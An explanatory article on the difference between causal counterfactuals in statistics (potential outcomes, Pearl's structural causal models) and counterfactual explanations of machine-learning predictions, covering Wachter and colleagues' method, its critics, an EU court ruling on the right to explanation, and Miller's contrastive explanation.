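# Counterfactual explanations, causal counterfactuals and the name "contrastive explanation"

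## What a counterfactual is in causal statistics

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been the case if something had gone differently, such as "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Researchers in two fields use the word as a technical term with different meanings. In causal statistics, a counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular person in the world under other circumstances. In explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models intelligible to people, a "counterfactual explanation" describes which changes to the inputs would have led a model to a different prediction for one person. The two ideas tend to appear in the same cases, and writers have variously confused, separated and combined them. Some would avoid the confusion by calling the second idea "contrastive explanation" instead.

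Suppose a bank has refused someone a loan. The bank uses a classifier, a program trained on the records of past borrowers to sort new applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. The classifier takes in a list of features, x (income, savings, years at the current address), and returns a prediction, h(x). This prediction is separate from the real outcome, Y, which is whether the applicant would repay the loan and which nobody learns if the bank refuses it.

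The applicant might ask which inputs would have led the model to approve the application. Anyone with access to the program can find out by entering a higher income and running it again. The applicant might also ask what would have happened if they had acted differently, such as by taking the better-paid job they turned down last spring. Rerunning the program cannot answer that, because the job might have meant a move, higher rent and smaller savings, which would have changed several features at once, as well as the applicant's ability to repay. Both questions can be phrased as "what if I had earned more?", but the difference matters to anyone seeking recourse, meaning something a refused person can do to obtain a favourable decision.

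*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of counterfactual as if-then statements with an untrue "if" part. In causal statistics, the researcher chooses the "if" (this treatment instead of that one) and estimates the "then". In explainable AI, the "then" is already fixed (the loan is approved) and the task is to find an "if" that produces it. The paper also classes causal statistics as "causal" and explainable AI as "correlation". This is right about what a classifier learns from its data but can mislead, because the input does cause the prediction, so changing a number in the input can change the output. But there is no guarantee that income, savings and repayment are related in the world as they are in the classifier's formula.

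### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

Statisticians usually write the causal idea down with potential outcomes. The standard reference is Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, and the classic exposition is Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Suppose that a unit u, which can be a person, a household or a piece of laboratory equipment, could receive either a treatment t or a control c. The unit then has two potential responses. Y_t(u) is the response we would observe if u received the treatment, and Y_c(u) is the response we would observe if the same u received the control. The causal effect of t on u, relative to c, is the difference

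Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

The definition includes the words "relative to c" because an effect is always the effect of one thing compared with another, even when the other is only "not t".

Holland gives the example of a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. We can see the child's score after the new programme or after the standard one, but not both, because the child lives through the year only once. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Even when we flick a light switch and compare the room with the light on and off, we have to assume that the room is otherwise the same from one moment to the next. If the bulb had been flickering by itself all evening, we could not safely infer the switch's effect from that comparison.

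That assumption of sameness is one of two ways around the problem. Scientists routinely make it with well-understood equipment, though they can never fully test it. The other way is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on an individual. The mean of Y_t − Y_c over a population equals the mean of Y_t minus the mean of Y_c, so we can estimate the two means from different people. For example, some children take the new programme and others take the old one. If the method of assignment is sound, the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes estimates the average effect.

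The average effect does not answer the refused applicant's question about their own case. If half the patients in a trial recover with a drug and half recover without it, the average effect is zero. The drug may do nothing for anybody, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half. The trial results would be identical in both cases, so a statement about one patient needs more than the trial.

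Holland also restricts what can count as a cause. It must be possible to expose each unit to either treatment, so a pupil's schooling can cause a test score but, in his view, the pupil's race or gender cannot. This restriction creates a problem for questions such as what a bank would have decided if an applicant had been of a different sex.

### Equations that can be broken one at a time

The extra something usually takes the form of a structural causal model (SCM), the framework associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM divides its variables into two groups. Background variables, written U, stand for everything that comes from outside the model, and researchers generally cannot observe them. Each of the remaining variables has an equation of its own, which says how its value arises from its direct causes (its "parents") and its background term:

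V_i := f_i(parents of V_i, U_i).

The sign := means that the right-hand side of the equation produces the left, and not the reverse. A probability distribution over the background terms completes the model. If no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables, fixing all the background terms determines every other variable. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), one full set of background values therefore corresponds to Holland's unit, such as a particular patient or customer, with all the details that the model does not specify.

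An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing the variable's own equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. The notation is do(X := x). *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an espresso machine to show why this differs from observing that X equals x. On a working machine, the barometer measures the pressure in the boiler, so if it reads zero, you can infer that the pressure is low. If you break the barometer and force the needle to zero, the reading is the same, but the pressure no longer controls the needle and the boiler is unchanged.

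Potential outcomes are now derived from the model instead of assumed at the start. The potential outcome of Y for unit u under do(X := x) is the value of Y that solves the altered equations when the background terms take u's values.

### Abduction, action, prediction

Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual about one individual has three steps, and a small example in von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, is simple enough to do by hand. The model is

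X := U_X

Y := X + U_Y

Z := X + Y + U_Z,

where the three background terms are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The letters stand for nothing in particular, but it may help to read X as a person's schooling, Y as their salary and Z as their savings, all measured as distances above or below the population average. (Y is now just the middle variable, not the repayment of a loan.) We observe one individual with X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. What would have happened to this individual had Y been 3?

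The first step is abduction, in which we infer the background terms from the observed values. Since X = 1, U_X must be 1. Since Y = 2 and X contributed 1 of that, U_Y is 1. X and Y together contribute 3 to Z, but Z is only 2, so U_Z = −1. In the savings reading, this person saves less than their schooling and salary would suggest.

The action step is the intervention do(Y := 3). It replaces the equation for Y with Y := 3 and leaves the equations for X and Z unchanged.

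The prediction step runs the altered model with the background terms from the abduction step. X is still 1, because changing Y does not affect the variables upstream of it; a raise today does not change anyone's schooling. Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Had Y been 3, this individual would have had X = 1 and Z = 3.

The result is a structural counterfactual, which is the values a particular individual's variables would have had under an intervention, with that individual's background terms held fixed. The −1 makes the answer specific to this person, since a below-average saver in the actual world remains one in the imagined world.

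### Three questions about Y = 3

The question just answered is easily confused with two others that use the same model and the same number. The first is what Z we should expect if we know only that someone's Y is 3. Y is the sum of X and U_Y, which vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of it, and our best guess for X is 1.5. Z then averages 1.5 + 3 + 0 = 4.5. The 1.5 is included because people with high salaries tend to have had more schooling, which also adds to their savings.

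Suppose instead that we set Y to 3 for everybody. We can no longer infer anything about schooling from salary, because everyone has the same salary regardless of schooling. X keeps its population average of 0, and Z averages 0 + 3 + 0 = 3.

| Question | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| What do we expect of someone whose Y we see to be 3? | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| What happens on average if we set Y to 3 for everyone? | 0 on average | 3 on average |
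| What would this individual's values have been, had Y been set to 3? | exactly 1 | exactly 3 |

The two 3s in the last column match by coincidence. Our individual has one unit more schooling than average and one unit less of the unexplained part of savings, and these differences cancel. If we had observed Z = 5 instead of 2, abduction would have given U_Z = 2 and the answer for that individual would have been Z = 6, but the average under the intervention would still have been 3. The first two answers also have a spread around them, while the third has none only because the three observations in this example determine all three background terms.

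These are the three levels of what Pearl calls the causal hierarchy, or the ladder of causation. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) names them association, intervention and counterfactual, and matches them with the activities of seeing, doing and imagining. Its example for the top level asks what Joe, who has a certain salary and two years of college, would earn had he finished college. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions on the lower levels, but not the other way round. For example, a shop cannot work out from its sales records alone what will happen if it doubles its price, and we cannot learn from a drug trial how the people who took the drug would have fared without it.

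The three levels can give very different answers. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an imaginary disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. Resistant patients all survive if they take the drug, which helps them but is fatal to everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it when they see a certain symptom, which only resistant patients show. As a result, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't, and the drug looks very effective. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everyone, so on average the drug lowers survival.

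The same three steps can estimate whether patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. Abduction can no longer identify each patient's background terms, so it gives probabilities for them instead. Nearly all of these patients are non-resistant. If they are given the drug in the altered model, only the resistant few survive, so the answer is about 2%, not 74% or 25%.

The 2% comes from the equations. No experiment could have produced it, since that would require bringing the dead patients back and treating them. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all SCMs, data from one level are not enough to answer the questions on the levels above. This is a serious weakness of structural counterfactuals, and their main one. Two researchers can agree on every observation and every trial, but write down different equations and reach different conclusions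 about the same person. Some critics, including the statistician Philip Dawid, have regarded such statements as unscientific for roughly this reason. But people need the answers. A civil court holds a defendant responsible when the injury would probably not have happened but for the defendant's act, and, as Pearl points out, that is a question on the third level. So is the loan applicant's question about the job they turned down. It seems better to ask such questions and be open about the assumptions than to answer an easier question by mistake.

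The word "interventional" is used in two ways. Bareinboim and colleagues use it on its own for the middle level, the average result of setting a variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the answer about one individual an "interventional counterfactual", which is a third-level statement and means the same as a structural counterfactual. Here, "interventional" means that the imagined change comes about by overriding an equation. Backtracking, another way of answering the same question, leaves all the equations in place and lets the background terms differ.

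### The closest possible world

Philosophers had a theory of counterfactuals before Pearl had his equations. In the version David Lewis made famous in 1973, "if A had been the case, C would have been" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces the idea back to Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and a passage by William Todd in 1964. Lewis did not think there had to be a closest world. If an applicant is shorter than two metres, for example, then for any world in which they are taller than that, there is another in which their height is nearer to their actual one. A more common complaint is that "similar" is too vague; the linguist Angelika Kratzer wrote that the theory "stays vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp". Lewis pictured the closest world as departing from ours through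 a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature, and Pearl offered replacing an equation as a precise substitute for the miracle. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought the phrase "nearest possible world" into explainable AI, where they used it for a nearby list of input values.

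## Counterfactual explanations as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defined them

The idea of a counterfactual explanation is a few years older than the name. In 2014, Martens and Provost studied a problem in online advertising in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. Companies do not want their advertisements to appear beside pornography or hate speech, so some firms use a classifier to keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. People then ask why a particular page lost its advertising, and inspecting the classifier does not help much. The classifier in the study had a vocabulary of 73,730 words, and even the 2,000 words with the largest weights accounted for fewer than half of its decisions.

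Martens and Provost proposed to explain the classification of a single web page with a set of words from that page. Removing all of these words makes the classifier put the page in a different class, but removing only some of them does not. For one page labeled "adult", the set was welcome, fiction, erotic, enter, bdsm and adult. "Welcome" fits because the entrance pages of such sites greet visitors and ask them to confirm their age.

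Trying every combination of words would take far too long on most pages, so Martens and Provost's program deletes each word in turn, keeps the deletion that moves the page's score furthest towards the other class, and then deletes more words along with it until the label changes. They prove that, when a classifier only adds up the weights of the words, this method finds the shortest possible explanation.

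Their definition does not use the word "counterfactual", but Shmueli and colleagues count it as the first counterfactual explanation. The definition suits text because deleting a word clearly means setting its count to zero. Changing an income, however, requires deciding how far to move it and in which direction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) pointed out this limit in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* and gave a definition that also covers numbers. They used the name "counterfactual explanation", which is still in use.

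### The template and the search

In Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's opening example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and adds, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The general form is roughly this: the model gave score p because the variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and if V had taken the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, the model would have given score p′.

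Wachter and colleagues arrived at this form through the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers, including Robert Nozick, have held that a person S knows p only if S would not believe p if p were false. Wachter and colleagues changed the condition to "If q were false, S would not believe p", and said that q then explains why S believes p. The explanation need not be a good reason for the belief; in their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. If S is a classifier, we can report what its verdict depends on "without knowledge of any causal relationship between q and p".

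Many different inputs would usually have led to approval, and the template does not say which of them to report. Wachter and colleagues choose the inputs closest to the actual ones. Let x be the applicant's actual inputs, h the model and y′ the prediction the applicant was hoping for. The search looks for the list of inputs x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (h(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared term measures how far the model's prediction for x′ is from the target y′. The term d(x, x′) measures how far x′ has moved from the applicant's real record. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. If λ is small, the sum is lowest when x′ stays near x and the loan is still refused. Maximising over λ penalises any remaining miss heavily. In practice the program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again, until the prediction is close enough to y′.

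Engineers train neural networks with the same kind of calculation, but they use it to adjust the model's weights rather than the example. The search can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

For the distance they suggest

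d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − xₖ′| / MADₖ,

a sum over all features k of the size of the change, divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD, take each person's distance from the median and then take the median of those distances. Suppose five borrowers earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000. The median is £30,000, the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £70,000, and the MAD is £10,000. A rise from £30,000 to £45,000 then has a length of 1.5. If the MAD of savings were £2,000, an extra £3,000 in savings would be just as long. The division makes pounds comparable with years or exam marks, and it is not thrown off by outliers: the richest borrower could earn ten times as much and the MAD would be the same. (It does need a patch for some yes-or-no features. If more than half of the people share one value, the MAD is zero.)

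The distance sums absolute rather than squared changes to favor short explanations, which are easier to follow. With squares, moving two features by one unit each gives a distance of 2, while moving one feature by two units gives 4, so the search spreads small changes across all the features. With absolute values, both distances are 2, and the search tends to put the whole change into the few features that affect the prediction most.

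### A law student's predicted grade

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on the records of American law students. A small neural network predicts a student's first-year grade from three inputs: race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). A prediction of 0 means an average grade. Even this small network has 941 weights, and listing them would not explain the prediction to the student.

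One black student with a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28.0 gets a prediction of −0.77. Which inputs would have given 0? With ordinary squared distance and no scaling, the search returned a GPA of 3.5, an LSAT score of 28.1 and a race of −0.3. The records code white as 0 and black as 1, so −0.3 describes nobody. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept whichever answer was nearer. The result depends heavily on the distance:

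| | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared distance, no scaling | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared distance, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute distance, divided by the MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

GPAs vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so without scaling, a large change in GPA counts as small. The search therefore proposed a GPA of 5.3 for this student and −1.6 for another. The MAD version does not change the GPA. Its explanation is that this student would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had an LSAT score of 33.5.

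The sentence shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. A sentence that left race out would not have shown that the prediction did not depend on it. For a white student with a prediction of −0.57, the same network yields an explanation that mentions only the exam. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that each explanation describes some of the things a decision depended on, and that there may be others.

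### What is left of Lewis's possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues describe x′ as the "closest possible world", but they reverse Lewis's test. Lewis starts from the "if" clause and checks what holds in the closest worlds where it is true. Wachter and colleagues find the closest "world" where the model approves the loan and report its difference from the actual one as the "if" clause.

Possible worlds are also simpler here than in Lewis's account, where each is a complete way things could have been, with a history and laws of nature. In the law school example, a world is a row of three numbers, and whoever writes the distance formula decides which rows count as close. Wachter and colleagues do not claim to have found the right formula, and they expect the choice to vary from case to case. They also think several nearby worlds will often be more useful to a person than the single closest one.

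A row of numbers close to the original may not describe a possible world, as the race value of −0.3 showed. The same is true of images. Researchers have long known how to make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people can hardly see the change. Wachter and colleagues call this alteration "a counterfactual by a different name", because finding it means solving much the same problem as finding a counterfactual. Yet nobody would accept the altered pixels as an explanation.

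Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell say their method has more in common with Pearl's "mini-surgeries" on equations than with Lewis's miracles, because it alters chosen variables directly. But when Pearl's method sets someone's salary, their savings change as a result, whereas the template for these explanations requires every other variable to stay as it was. In a medical example from the same paper, a network estimates the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight measurements. One woman is told that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. The explanation keeps her blood sugar at its recorded value, although insulin and blood sugar affect each other in the body.

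Wachter and colleagues had two reasons for not using a causal model. First, people can use an explanation to check their records for mistakes. A clerk who mistypes an applicant's income doesn't change the applicant's savings, so changing one entry and keeping the others is the right way to find that kind of error. They also thought it unrealistic to expect an organisation to work out how age, pregnancies and body mass index influence one another and then explain the result to the public. Without a causal model, however, the changed inputs are not yet advice, because a person who acts on one feature may also change others.

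### A causal claim about a program

The explanation is still causal even though it leaves out the causes at work in the applicant's life, because setting a program's input is an intervention on the program. We could write the classifier as a structural causal model with a single equation, prediction := h(x), and no background term. Then there is nothing to infer in the abduction step, the action step is typing in £45,000, and the prediction step is running the program. Holland's Fundamental Problem disappears as well, because we can run the same program on the same record twice, with and without the change. Martens and Provost could therefore say that accuracy was not a major concern for their explanations, since anyone who doubts one can delete the words it lists and run the classifier again.

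Changing one input while keeping the others fixed is also a standard way to test for a cause. The philosopher James Woodward calls X a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while the remaining variables keep their values. This is easy to test with a program, since we can enter any numbers for income and savings. The number entered causes the output because the bank runs the classifier on a computer. If we consider the classifier only as a mathematical function, its input doesn't cause its output, just as 3 does not cause 3 + 4 to equal 7.

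The bank's sentence about £45,000 is therefore true of the program, and the bank can check it quickly. The same sentence could be false as a structural counterfactual about the applicant, for instance if taking the better-paid job would have led the applicant to take out a large car loan.

### The two kinds of research side by side

Shmueli and colleagues compare the use of counterfactuals in causal inference and in explainable AI point by point:

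| | Causal inference | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate a causal effect | Explain a predicted outcome |
| Quantity sought | A difference in outcomes | Changes to the inputs |
| Level | A sample | One case |
| What the researcher modifies | The model | The data |
| Assumptions | About how the world produced the data | About the given predictive model |
| Signs of quality | Standard errors, significance, robustness tests | Feasible changes, few of them |

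In their recruitment examples, a researcher in causal inference asks whether race affects the probability of being invited to a job interview. A researcher in explainable AI instead tells one applicant that a résumé listing Python and AI would have changed the prediction from "rejected" to "invited".

The most important difference is probably in the assumptions. To estimate an effect, researchers usually have to assume that one person's treatment does not alter another person's outcome. They also have to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how each would respond to it. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether this is true. To explain a prediction, they need a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and sometimes access to its training data or internal calculations.

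This also helps to explain why causal inference estimates the outcome of a given change, while explainable AI searches for a change that would produce a given outcome. A researcher can run a classifier on any input and see the result, but can't see how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. Because thousands of different inputs might have led to approval, the researcher needs a distance measure to choose among them.

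Two of their contrasts are too simple. A structural counterfactual and a counterfactual explanation are both about one individual, so they don't differ in level, although research on average effects does work with samples. Their label of "correlation" for explainable AI is also hard to reconcile with their own remark that a counterfactual explanation describes "what causes the model (f) to generate a certain prediction".

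### Do these statements explain anything?

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that a statement can be true and causal and still explain very little. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000, and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. The program may ignore any rise in salary that leaves it below $35,000, or $34,000 might also have been enough if he had enrolled on an MBA. Mr Jones cannot tell, because a single changed record doesn't show how important each feature is, how the prediction varies with it or how features combine. They add that physicists would not accept a list of such instances in place of an equation.

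The CLEAR method follows Woodward's theory of explanation, which requires a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect. CLEAR is meant to supply one by generating many altered versions of a person's record, running them through the model and fitting an equation to the results. In one example, a network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the record to "married" raises the network's probability to 0.57. The fitted equation predicts 0.61, and CLEAR reports the 0.04 error along with the equation.

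An equation accurate enough to be useful may be too complicated for a bank customer. White and d'Avila Garcez accept this drawback and suggest that a data scientist should see the full equation, while a customer might only want to know which features mattered most. This concedes much to Wachter and colleagues, who were writing for the customer.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, asks the narrower question of whether counterfactual explanations identify real causes of a model's output. Baron applies Woodward's definition of a cause to the program itself and concludes that these explanations always identify at least one. Income is a cause if changing it alone reverses the decision, while income and marital status are each part of a cause if the decision changes only when both change. Martens and Provost's definition excludes features that changed along with the rest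 but had no effect on the decision. An exact solution to the search of Wachter and colleagues would also exclude them, because changing them adds distance without bringing the prediction any closer to the target.

However, the explanation may leave causes out. If a small change in one feature would reverse the decision, and so would a larger change in another, both features are causes, but a search for the closest record finds only the first. Baron describes an applicant named Alex who suspects that a bank's model has used his race against him. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure under which changing someone's race always counts as a larger change than changing anything else. Its explanations would all be true, but race would never appear in them when some other change could reverse the decision.

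Baron's remedy is to give people two lists, one of all the causes of the output and another of nearby changes they might feasibly make. The number of combinations to check could be enormous, and Baron leaves open whether computers could check them.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test counterfactual explanations against different parts of Woodward's work. Woodward distinguishes naming a cause from explaining an effect, which also requires the generalisation that links them. Baron finds that counterfactual explanations satisfy Woodward's account of causes, though only partly, while White and d'Avila Garcez find that they don't satisfy his account of explanation. The applicant probably learns something true about why the program refused the loan, but not much about how the program works. Wachter and colleagues had promised only "some of the rationale" of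 a decision.

### The right to an explanation in European law

Wachter and colleagues wrote with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what they could change to get a better one in future. In their reading, the GDPR gave people no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The only passage that mentions such a right is in the preamble, which is not binding. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but Wachter and colleagues took this to mean general information about the system.

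They therefore proposed that organisations should go beyond what the law requires and give counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even when a human had some part in them. Such explanations disclose little about the algorithm and nothing about other customers, so companies would have less reason to refuse them on grounds of trade secrecy or privacy.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since read the regulation differently. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. On 27 February 2025 the court held that Article 15 gives people in her position "a genuine right to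 an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

The judgment then comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. It says the Austrian court that referred the case "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that giving this information "could in particular be appropriate".

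The judges allowed a national court to accept such information in a case of this kind but did not require companies to provide it, so the ruling falls short of endorsing the 2017 proposal. They did not mention a closest set of inputs, and showing "how far a variation" would matter may require more than one altered record. The company must also describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. A lender that sends only the sentence about £45,000 could not be confident that it had complied.

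According to the court, the right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. Baron's worry about missing causes therefore matters in practice, because Alex could receive a true statement about his income and still not learn that he had grounds to complain about the use of his race.

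## Tim Miller's account of contrastive explanation

People who ask why a bank refused them a loan usually expected to get it. Philosophers and psychologists had studied such questions for decades before people asked them about classifiers, and the computer scientist Tim Miller brought this research into explainable AI. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys over 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help everyone else.

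Miller highlights four findings. People pick out one or two causes from many, and biases affect which ones. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They treat explaining as part of a conversation, so what they say depends on what they think the other person believes. And when they ask "Why P?", they generally mean "Why P rather than Q?" P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what they expected or imagined instead. A contrastive explanation answers a question of this form.

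The right answer to a "why" question depends on the foil, which people often leave unstated. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

The survey also cites two philosophers, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who disagree that every why-question has a foil. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, to find out how it fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. A refused applicant is probably surprised, so the loan case is contrastive on either view.

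Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, uses a program that identifies animals in photographs to show how a foil shortens an answer. If the program labels a picture "crow" and someone asks why, a good answer might mention the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But if they ask why it chose "crow" instead of "magpie", they already know that the animal is a bird. Magpies have beaks and feathers too, so the answer should mention only what differs, such as the magpie's white colouring.

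### Lewis, Temple and Lipton on "rather than"

Philosophers have disagreed about what counts as an answer to a contrastive question. David Lewis proposed in 1986 that, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should name a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis visited Monash University in Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford. Monash's invitation explains the choice because it would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. His wish to see good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

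The philosopher Peter Lipton thought this test was too permissive. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it caused the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Yet it would no longer explain why Lewis chose Monash.

Lipton proposed the difference condition in 1990. On this view, a good answer names something that helped to cause P and that had no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's failure to happen. The Monash invitation therefore explains the choice only if Oxford sent no invitation. Lipton looks for what was missing from the actual history, in which Q did not happen, whereas Lewis considers what the history of Q would have contained.

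Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive explanation needs no special theory. Someone who asks "Why P rather than Q?" assumes that P is true and Q is false, so Temple treats the question as an ordinary one, "Why P and not-Q?" Miller reports Lipton's reply that the ordinary question takes more to answer. We would have to explain both P and not-Q, but we can often answer the contrastive question without knowing all the causes of either.

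Temple could respond that people seldom list every cause when they answer an ordinary why-question either. Lipton also argues against the idea that we first explain P and then note that P ruled out Q. If contrastive explanation worked that way, whatever explained P relative to one foil that P ruled out would explain it relative to all the others. But suppose that Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs especially well. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, if Williams is good at altitude too.

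The difference condition works best when there are two real cases to compare. Smith developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones did not. If Smith was the only one with untreated syphilis, that explains the contrast. Lipton admits that the condition is harder to apply when there is only one case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the corresponding event was absent. The same problem arises when a refused loan applicant asks "Why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me?", because the accepted record is imaginary. The applicant would have two actual records to compare if the question were "Why did the bank refuse me and accept my neighbour?"

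Lipton also explains why people name a foil. When we ask why something happened, we are often asking what would have been different earlier if it had not happened, and that is usually too vague to answer. Johnson could have lost in many ways. If we specify that Christie won instead, we have fewer possibilities to consider. Comparing with a second case that actually happened narrows them further, because we hold fixed whatever the two cases share. If we ask why there was a famine in India and not in other countries that had the same drought, we set the drought aside and might look at food reserves.

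Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's search for a counterfactual explanation also starts from a different outcome and works backwards to what would have come before it. The same difficulty arises, and they deal with it by choosing the nearest record.

### Two things to call "counterfactual"

Some writers covered in Miller's survey call Q "the counterfactual case". Miller warns that "this is not the same counterfactual that one refers to when determining causality". To find out whether C caused E, we imagine that C did not happen (a hypothetical non-cause) and ask whether E would still have happened. In a contrastive question, we imagine a different outcome in place of E. To keep the two apart, Miller reserves "counterfactual" for the case without the cause and calls the alternative outcome the foil.

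In the loan example, an income of £45,000 in place of £30,000 is a counterfactual in this sense, and approval is the foil. This is a different distinction from the one between explaining a model and estimating causes in the world, because each of those activities involves both a hypothetical cause and a hypothetical outcome:

| | Hypothetical cause | Hypothetical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the bank's program | The program receives an income of £45,000 | The program approves the loan |
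| Reasoning about the applicant's life | The applicant takes the better-paid job | The applicant repays the loan |

Miller's warning is about the difference between the two columns. Keeping people from mistaking a statement about the program for advice about their lives requires separating the two rows, and the term "foil" does not do that.

The rule in Miller's survey would even favour the existing name. Shmueli and colleagues observe that researchers in causal inference typically apply "counterfactual" to an outcome that did not occur, while those in explainable AI apply it to the inputs. Under Miller's rule, the changed inputs can keep the name, but the statisticians' phrase "counterfactual outcome" fits badly.

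### A bee rather than a fly

The 2021 paper turns the difference condition into a formal definition. It builds on work by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who had used structural causal models to define what it means for one event to be an actual cause of another. Miller's main example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods by five features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
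|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program answers "unknown" for any other combination. As Miller points out, having eight legs does not make a real animal a spider. Its genes make it a spider and also give it the legs. But the number of legs does cause the program's answer, so a causal model can describe the program even though the same model would be wrong about the animals.

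In the version of Halpern and Pearl's definition that Miller uses, something is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions. First, both the cause and the event happened. Second, the event would not have happened if the cause's variables had taken some other values, perhaps with certain other variables held at their actual values. Third, the cause contains nothing unnecessary. Having six legs is therefore an actual cause of the answer "bee", because with any other number of legs the program would have answered "unknown". The other four features are also actual causes, for the same reason.

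A contrastive cause is a pair. The first half gives the actual values of some variables, and the second half gives different values for the same variables. In plain words, Miller's conditions are:

1. The actual values are at least part of a cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the other values are at least part of a cause of the foil.
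4. No variable has the same value in both halves. (This is Lipton's difference condition.)
5. The pair includes as many variables as the other conditions permit.

Suppose the program has labelled a picture "bee" and someone asks why it did not choose "fly". In the table, bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so the fourth condition eliminates those features. The two contrastive causes that remain are the bee's stinger, which a fly lacks, and its four wings, where a fly has two. Someone who knows only one of these can still give a useful answer. "It has four wings instead of two" explains why the program did not choose "fly", even if we don't know how many eyes the animal has.

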